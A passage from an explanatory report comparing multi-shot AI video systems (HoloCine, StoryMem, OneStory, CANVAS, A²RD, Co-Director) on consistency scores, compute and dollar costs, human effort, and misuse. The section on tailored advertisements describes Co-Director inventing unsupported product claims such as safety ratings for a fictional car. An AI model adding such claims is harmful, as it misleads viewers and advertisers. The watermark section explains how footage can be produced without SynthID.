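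Meta's *OneStory* (An, Jia and colleagues, 2025) keeps the frames of all earlier shots and trains part of the network to score how relevant each one is to the next shot's description. The video model receives the highest-scoring frames, with the most relevant in the finest detail. The description of the last shot in Ilse's story mentions the workshop, so the network should retrieve frames from the first shot rather than those of the boy's door.

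OneStory was trained on 60,000 videos of two or three shots, yet it can produce ten-shot videos about a minute long. The full system scored 0.587 for character consistency, compared with 0.515 for a version that received only the last frame of the previous shot. In the examples, characters' faces stayed the same when the prompt called for different clothes.

### How far the trained models are ahead

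The HoloCine, StoryMem and OneStory papers all compare against the same kind of baseline, in which StoryDiffusion, a 2024 method, generates matching stills and a version of Wan animates them. Their results can therefore be compared, but only roughly and only as percentages, because the papers measure consistency differently.

| Tested by | Trained model | StoryDiffusion with Wan | Trained model's score | Lead |
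|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoloCine's developers | HoloCine | 0.736 | 0.751 | 2.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | HoloCine | 0.460 | 0.463 | 0.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | StoryMem | 0.460 | 0.507 | 10.1% |
| An and colleagues (characters) | OneStory | 0.563 | 0.587 | 4.3% |

StoryMem's lead is substantial, but HoloCine's lead nearly disappears in a test by another team. The rival pipeline also has no agents to check or correct the stills, so beating it doesn't show that a trained model would beat CANVAS or A²RD. These scores measure how similar the shots look, so a system can raise them by producing repetitive shots. The empty glass probably raised HoloCine's score.

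Google's papers don't settle the question either. They compare CANVAS only with other systems that generate still images, and A²RD mainly with last-frame chaining and other multi-agent systems. They compare Co-Director with Veo, Wan and Kling, but only on 12-second advertisements. None of these comparisons includes Self Forcing, HoloCine, StoryMem or OneStory. The omission is easiest to understand for CANVAS, since it generates stills, though the StoryMem team created one of its benchmarks, ST-Bench, for video.

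Mondal and colleagues suggest that models trained on long videos could serve as an upper bound for methods like theirs, but the table gives little reason to think so. If an unchecked pipeline from 2024 comes within 2 percent of HoloCine, a system that also plans and corrects its stills might well overtake it.

### Clip lengths in products

Commercial models also generate longer clips than they used to. *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced on 5 November that Google's new model could natively generate and edit 15 seconds of video, with better consistency. That is 50 percent longer than before, according to *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026). The previous version, introduced in August in *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* (Nangia and Fortin, 2026), reportedly offered 40-second extensions. An extension continues an existing video in a further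 step, so its length is not directly comparable with that of a single clip.

ByteDance has gone further with Seedance 2.5, released on 31 July 2026, which generates 30 seconds of video in one run, up from 15. According to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), those 30 seconds can contain several connected shots with a beginning, a turning point and an ending. Users can also extend a video repeatedly until it lasts several minutes. For each run they can supply up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as references, so the model can receive far more than a keyframe and a sentence.

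The company says characters and settings stay consistent through these extensions. Reviewers who tried the model for the Chinese technology site TMTPost found that its videos were longer and steadier than before but that details still fell short (*Seedance2.5来了，字节能打败自己吗？*, 2026).

### The case for directing from outside

A system that works from outside the video model can work with different models. A²RD has already run with three and could presumably use a later one. HoloCine and StoryMem are each tied to a version of Wan, and their developers would have to repeat the training to benefit from a better model. The two Omni releases were only ten weeks apart, so being able to switch models is an advantage.

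People can also read and change what an outside system has recorded. CANVAS's plan lists where the clock is in every shot, and a user could correct a wrong entry before the system draws anything. Whatever HoloCine retains about the glass exists only as numbers inside the network, so a user who spots a mistake can do little except change the prompt and generate the scene again.

Outside systems are also better suited to events that change the story's world. The trained models learn mainly to make shots match, but events in a story sometimes require a shot to differ from earlier ones. If a character fills a glass, a language model can work out from the text that the glass is now full, and a check against its plan can catch a clip that still shows it empty.

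### The case for training

Plans and keyframes omit many details. A still picture doesn't show how Ilse walks, and a written summary includes only what the language model selected. A video model with access to earlier frames can pick up details that nobody listed, such as HoloCine's blue magnet. When it generates all the shots together, it can also adjust the first shot to fit the last, whereas A²RD never revises a clip it has accepted.

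Training also happens only once, while an outside system spends compute on retries for every video. Huang and colleagues' main training run took about 1.5 hours on 64 GPUs, or 96 GPU-hours. Before that, they generated 16,000 examples with the original model, which at 103 seconds per clip would have taken roughly another 460 GPU-hours.

The total equals the compute needed to generate about 19,000 five-second clips with the original model. If an outside system made one extra version of each clip on average, its retries would use as much compute after about 27 hours of finished video. This rough estimate leaves out the fine-tuning on the examples and assumes that training removes the need for retries. Neither Self Forcing nor its successors have shown that it does so for stories with many shots, and training a larger model such as HoloCine takes much more compute.

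Longer clips could also make parts of the outside layer unnecessary. A 12-second advertisement with four shots, the kind Song and colleagues used to test Co-Director, now fits in a single run of Omni 1.2 Flash or Seedance 2.5. Someone would still have to choose the creative direction and check the product, but there would be no separate clips to keep consistent. The argument is much weaker for a ten-minute film, which would still take 20 runs of 30 seconds, with 19 joins between them.

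### A comparison at equal cost

A²RD, HoloCine and StoryMem can all run on Wan 2.2, which makes a fair comparison practical. Researchers could give each system the same stories, reference pictures and GPU time per finished minute. The GPU time would have to include running the language models that plan and check, so an open multimodal model should replace Gemini, whose compute use outsiders can't measure. The researchers would report the compute used for training separately, along with the number of videos needed to offset it.

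The comparison should give each system equal computing time. A trained model that makes a film in one pass should use its remaining time to make more films, with the same judge choosing the best. Otherwise, A²RD could win simply by having more attempts. The difference in speed can be very large. In the time the original Wan model takes to make one five-second clip, the Self Forcing model can make about twenty.

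The stories should last one, three and ten minutes and include long absences and permanent changes, such as a broken window or a clock that someone gives away. HoloCine could be tested only at one minute, the longest length it was trained for. People who don't know which system made each film would count the errors, separating things that changed without a reason from things that should have changed and didn't. The trained models would probably do better on the first kind of error and the outside systems on the second, since only the outside systems keep a written record of events. If StoryMem made fewer errors of both kinds at every length and budget, there would be little reason to keep A²RD's memory and correction loops around a model like Wan.

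The comparison should also include StoryMem with A²RD's checks added, because the two approaches can be combined. Zhang and colleagues write that a person or a multimodal model could review the stored keyframes, although they didn't do this in their tests. For example, a reviewer could remove the keyframe of the clock on the shelf once the boy has the clock.

They also found that written descriptions help where pictures alone are ambiguous. In a story about a boy called Sheldon, their model lost track of him after a scene in a classroom full of children. Consistency improved when the prompt for every shot mentioned his bow tie and plaid shirt. A²RD's text records supply such descriptions automatically.

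HoloCine is harder to combine with a correction loop than StoryMem or OneStory. If the fourth shot is wrong, HoloCine's published method has to regenerate the whole scene, and the new noise may spoil shots that were right. The other two finish one shot before starting the next, so a checking model could examine each shot before its frames enter the memory.

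## Cost, human work and misuse

A discarded clip costs as much to generate as one used in the film, and A²RD may discard five clips for each one it keeps. All four methods replace part of a person's work with extra runs of commercial models. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of the runs and on how much work the person still has to do.

### What the extra clips cost

Google charges by the second for Veo 3.1, the video model used in many of the tests. *Veo 3.1*, a page from the reseller LLM Gateway, lists Google's price as $0.20 to $0.40 per second. *The documentation for Veo 3.1 using table is incostient*, a customer's post on Google's developer forum, reports a price of $0.40 per second in the documentation but $0.40 per video on another Google page. The reseller's page supports the per-second price. Both sources are second-hand, so the amounts below are estimates.

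| Method | Finished video | Video generated | At $0.20 per second | At $0.40 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQQA | one 8-second clip | 5 clips, 40 seconds | $8 | $16 |
| Co-Director | 12 seconds | 4 films, 48 seconds | $9.60 | $19.20 |
| Last-frame chaining | 40 clips, 5 min 20 s | 40 clips, 320 seconds | $64 | $128 |
| A²RD | 40 clips, 5 min 20 s | up to 240 clips, 1,920 seconds | $384 | $768 |

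The table leaves out still images, speech and music. Do and colleagues estimate that language models add less than $0.50 per clip to A²RD's cost, or under $20 for the whole film.

The figure for A²RD assumes that every clip uses all six versions it is allowed. This is probably close to the truth, because the loop stops early only when a clip's average score reaches 9 out of 10, and clips in the tests averaged 7.9 at first and 8.5 after two rounds of correction. The paper is inconsistent about the number of rounds. The experimental settings allow two rounds of three versions each, but the estimate of running time includes a first round and two correction rounds. With three versions in each of three rounds, the film would cost up to $1,152.

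The figure for Co-Director could also be too low if the system trims its shots, which average three seconds, from Veo's typical eight. The four films would then take 128 seconds of generated video and cost up to $51.20. Song and colleagues ruled out trying all 36 combinations of creative options because it would cost nine times as much as making four films.

Newer models are cheaper. Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash costs about $0.10 per second of 720p video, according to *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash pricing* (Adi, 2026), so 240 clips would cost about $192. Google released the model after the A²RD paper was published, and the paper's results may not carry over to it.

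CANVAS makes no video, so Mondal and colleagues count calls to the models instead. For C characters, S shots and K candidate images per shot, the number is approximately

1 + C + S(1 + 3K)

For two characters and five shots, with three candidates per shot, CANVAS makes 1 + 2 + 5 × 10 = 53 model calls. Story2Board, the simplest rival, needs five. The difference in cost is probably smaller, because many of CANVAS's calls are only for planning or checking. CANVAS generates 17 images (15 candidates and two character pictures), compared with Story2Board's five.

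### Cheaper settings and waiting time

Users could spend less by running A²RD's parallel version, which corrects the stills but generates each clip only once. At the higher price, the video for the 40-clip film would then cost $128 instead of $768. In the human ratings of one-minute videos, the parallel version achieved about half of the full system's improvement over last-frame chaining.

The right number of candidates for CANVAS depends on the story. Choosing among candidates barely affected the scores for backgrounds and props, but it accounted for more than half of CANVAS's lead in the character scores. Generating only one candidate per shot would therefore work better for a story centered on a place than for one centered on characters. For the five-shot story, the formula gives 23 calls with one candidate per shot. There would be nothing to choose between, so the checks could be dropped,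 which would reduce the number to 13.

A²RD is also slow, because each clip has to wait for the one before it. Do and colleagues allow up to 10 seconds for a language-model call, 30 for a still and 120 for a clip. They conclude that A²RD takes less than 7.2 minutes longer per clip than VideoMemory, based on 12 extra language-model calls. Their formulas actually give up to 24 extra calls, since the paper divides the difference by two for no stated reason. The extra time per clip is then

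24 × 10 + 2 × 30 + 2 × 120 = 540 seconds

or nine minutes. By the same formulas, a film of 40 clips takes up to about eight hours, compared with an hour and a half for last-frame chaining. Both estimates assume enough hardware to make several versions at once in the time one would take.

Do and colleagues defend the delay by saying that a person would need tens of minutes per clip to inspect clips, rewrite prompts and generate new versions. They don't cite a measurement, but the estimate is plausible. Watching all 240 clips would take only 32 minutes, so a person would spend most of the time comparing them and working out what to change.

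### What a person still supplies and checks

| Method | A person supplies | The system does | A person still has to |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQQA | a prompt, sometimes with pictures | finds faults, rewrites the prompt, picks a clip | check the clip and fit it into a film |
| CANVAS | a description of every shot, with character pictures if available | plans continuity, draws and selects the images | check the plan and turn the images into a film |
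| Co-Director | a brief, a logo and product pictures | writes, films, adds sound and picks the best version | check the claims, the rights and the finished film |
| A²RD | a storyline or a shorter request, sometimes with pictures | plans, generates and corrects the clips | find and repair the remaining errors |

CANVAS leaves the most creative work to the user, who must supply a story already divided into shots. Co-Director leaves the least, but in the tests Song and colleagues still had to redo some of the generated product pictures it used as inputs, because the logo fit the product badly or the design looked too much like a real one. A company with a real product would have its own photographs, but Co-Director also invents people, props and places, and someone should check those for the same problem.

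The researchers did some of the creative work in advance. For Co-Director, they decided which strategies and styles an advertisement could have and what makes a good opening. For A²RD, Do and colleagues write that experts calibrated the scoring criteria during development. A user who wants a slow opening or a deliberately confusing room would have to rewrite the systems' instructions.

Repairs may cost little if someone can find the faults. In A²RD's ten-minute videos, about 13 of the 80 clips opened in a place that was clearly wrong. Each clip's opening frame is also the last frame of the clip before it, so correcting 13 frames could mean remaking 26 clips. Remaking each once would cost about $83 at the higher price. Someone would also need to watch the whole film and remember the earlier rooms, which the system was supposed to do for them.

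Sound needs a separate check, because A²RD's text records don't cover voices and none of its test criteria concerns sound. If Ilse spoke with different accents in two scenes, the published procedure wouldn't detect it.

### Hell Grind

Higgsfield, a San Francisco company whose platform offers video models from several developers, made the 95-minute science-fiction film *Hell Grind*, released in May 2026, entirely with AI-generated footage. ANI's *AI Film 'Hell Grind' premieres at Cannes Film Festival 2026* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that a team of 15 made the film within weeks for $500,000, including $400,000 for computing.

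These figures appear to come from the company. Bleasdale's *The sheer hell of Hell Grind, a fully AI-generated movie* cites Higgsfield's founder, Alex Mashrabov, for the budget, the team of 15 and the two-week production time. It adds that the film was screened in the town of Cannes, not as part of the festival. No Film School's *Watch the Trailer for the AI Sci-Fi Heist Feature Film* suggests that the budget reflects what the generations cost, or would cost, on Higgsfield's own platform. The company may therefore have spent less than a customer would.

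The team generated 16,181 videos for the first 25 minutes and kept 253 shots, according to Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film*. That is 64 generations for every finished shot, compared with A²RD's maximum of six. Prompts were often around 3,000 words long and each produced about 15 seconds of footage, so the team had roughly 67 hours of material for 25 minutes of film.

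The reported computing budget of $400,000 is consistent with this. If the rest of the film needed clips at the same rate, the budget comes to about $6.50 per generation, or $0.43 per second, which is close to the higher price for Veo. However, Love Horror's *'Hell Grind' Unveils First Fully AI-Generated Fantasy Trailer* reports that the production used ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Higgsfield's own models.

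At $0.40 per second, A²RD could generate 95 minutes of video with six versions of every clip for about $13,700. That is about a thirtieth of the computing cost of *Hell Grind*, but it doesn't mean A²RD could make the film for that amount, because its longest test videos lasted ten minutes and contained obvious errors. The film's team also chose among clips for acting, timing and style, and probably changed its mind about some scenes, so inconsistent footage explains only part of the difference in cost.

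Even 64 attempts per shot did not remove every fault. In *We Saw a Full-Length AI-Generated Feature at Cannes*, JoBlo's reviewer found the character designs relatively consistent but reported that the frame rate jittered constantly, the action scenes lacked weight, and one character briefly switched to a British accent.

Fifteen people is a small crew for a feature film. Song and colleagues mention a creative team of 200 behind Google DeepMind's collaborations with the director Darren Aronofsky, which include the short film *Ancestra*. They present Co-Director as a tool for people without such resources. It may be enough for someone who wants a 12-second advertisement. The closest comparison for a long film is still a production in which professionals wrote the prompts and chose the shots.

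### What people can use today

Co-Director is the easiest of the four to try because its project page links to the code. The project pages listed the benchmark data and the CANVAS code as coming later. The A²RD and VQQA papers do not list released code among their contributions, but both include many of the instructions given to the models, so a programmer could rebuild much of each system.

None of these methods requires a powerful computer. Mondal and colleagues note that CANVAS runs on a machine without a graphics processor because the large models run on the provider's servers. The user pays for each call to these models and depends on the provider to keep them available.

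The papers present the four methods as research systems, not products. Google sells the models that the methods direct, including Gemini, Veo and the newer Omni series. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* describes a model that takes text, images and video and returns video and text. It accepts up to ten images per prompt, enough to show Ilse, her clock and several views of the workshop. To use Co-Director's search or A²RD's corrections with that model, a customer would have to adapt existing code or write their own.

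### A different advertisement for every audience

Co-Director can invent claims about a product. In the family car example, the instructions for one version called for on-screen text with "factual evidence of safety ratings and door clearance measurements". The car is fictional, so it has no ratings. In another example, an athlete pulls at his shirt to show that the fabric circulates air and doesn't stick in 82 percent humidity. The video model would generate this demonstration whether or not the real shirt worked that way.

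A standard brief in the benchmark has no place to enter test results, and the storyline check has no separate criterion for whether an added claim is true. An advertiser would have to check every added claim, including those that appear only in the pictures.

The system also tailors each film to the viewer's gender, age, location and interests. Advertisers already tailor advertisements this way, but making a separate film for each group has been expensive. GenAd-Bench uses two genders, four age groups and 183 locations, which make 1,464 combinations. At $19.20 per film, the video for one advertisement per combination would cost about $28,000. People in different groups could then see different claims about the same product, and a journalist or regulator would have trouble finding them all.

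Tailoring a video to an audience can also produce stereotypes. The benchmark's judge rewards casting and settings that suit the target group and penalises a generic look, so a system can gain points by making the group obvious. The benchmark includes unconventional audiences partly to expose such biases, but the main results combine them with the stereotypical ones, so they don't show whether Co-Director does worse on unconventional audiences.

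There is no evidence yet that these films persuade people better than ordinary advertisements. The AI judge and the human raters scored how persuasive the films seemed, but nobody measured whether viewers bought anything or changed their minds. An advertiser could change that by replacing the judge's score with clicks or sales, and the bandit algorithm would then learn from what viewers did. A political campaign could use the same method to promote a candidate.

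### Fabricated footage and Google's watermark

Mondal and colleagues warn that more consistent images could help people produce misinformation, deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings, usually of a real person) and fabricated visual evidence. These methods add a limited risk. People can make a single fake clip without them, and eight seconds of Veo video cost at most $3.20. The methods matter when several clips have to agree, for example in fake footage of one event from three cameras. A door that moves between views can reveal such a fake, and CANVAS and A²RD are meant to remove such mistakes.

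Google's main technical safeguard is SynthID, an invisible watermark that software can detect. According to a blog post by the vendor WaveSpeedAI, *Gemini Omni Flash Shipped*, every video from Omni Flash carries the watermark, and people can check for it in the Gemini app and Chrome. The post also reports that Google left out voice-over editing and attributes this to concern about deepfakes in an election year.

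Detecting the mark is good evidence that a model with SynthID produced at least part of the footage, but not that the footage is misleading. An honest advertisement for Ilse's clock would carry the same mark as a fake news report, and the detector can't check whether the narrator's claims about the clock are true.

Failing to detect a SynthID watermark shows much less about where footage came from than detecting one does. The footage could come from a camera, from a model without SynthID, or from a Google model if later editing damaged the watermark. The methods in these papers can direct other companies' models, which makes it easy to produce video without SynthID. A²RD ran with the open models LTX-Video and Wan 2.2, and someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave out any step that adds a watermark.

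Such a film might use keyframes from a Google image model. But the video model generates new frames from each keyframe, so a watermark in the keyframe might not carry over to the video. Do and colleagues did not test this. A film can also combine clips from several models with real footage. A single result for the whole file, whether positive or negative, could then mislead, so an investigator would do better to check each clip separately.

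Ordinary processing might also weaken the mark. Co-Director joins its clips and adds sound, and social networks usually recompress uploaded videos. Researchers could test how useful SynthID is for such films by running the detector on finished videos before and after this processing, with known proportions of Google clips, other companies' clips and camera footage. They would need to report how many marked clips the detector missed and how often it flagged real footage.
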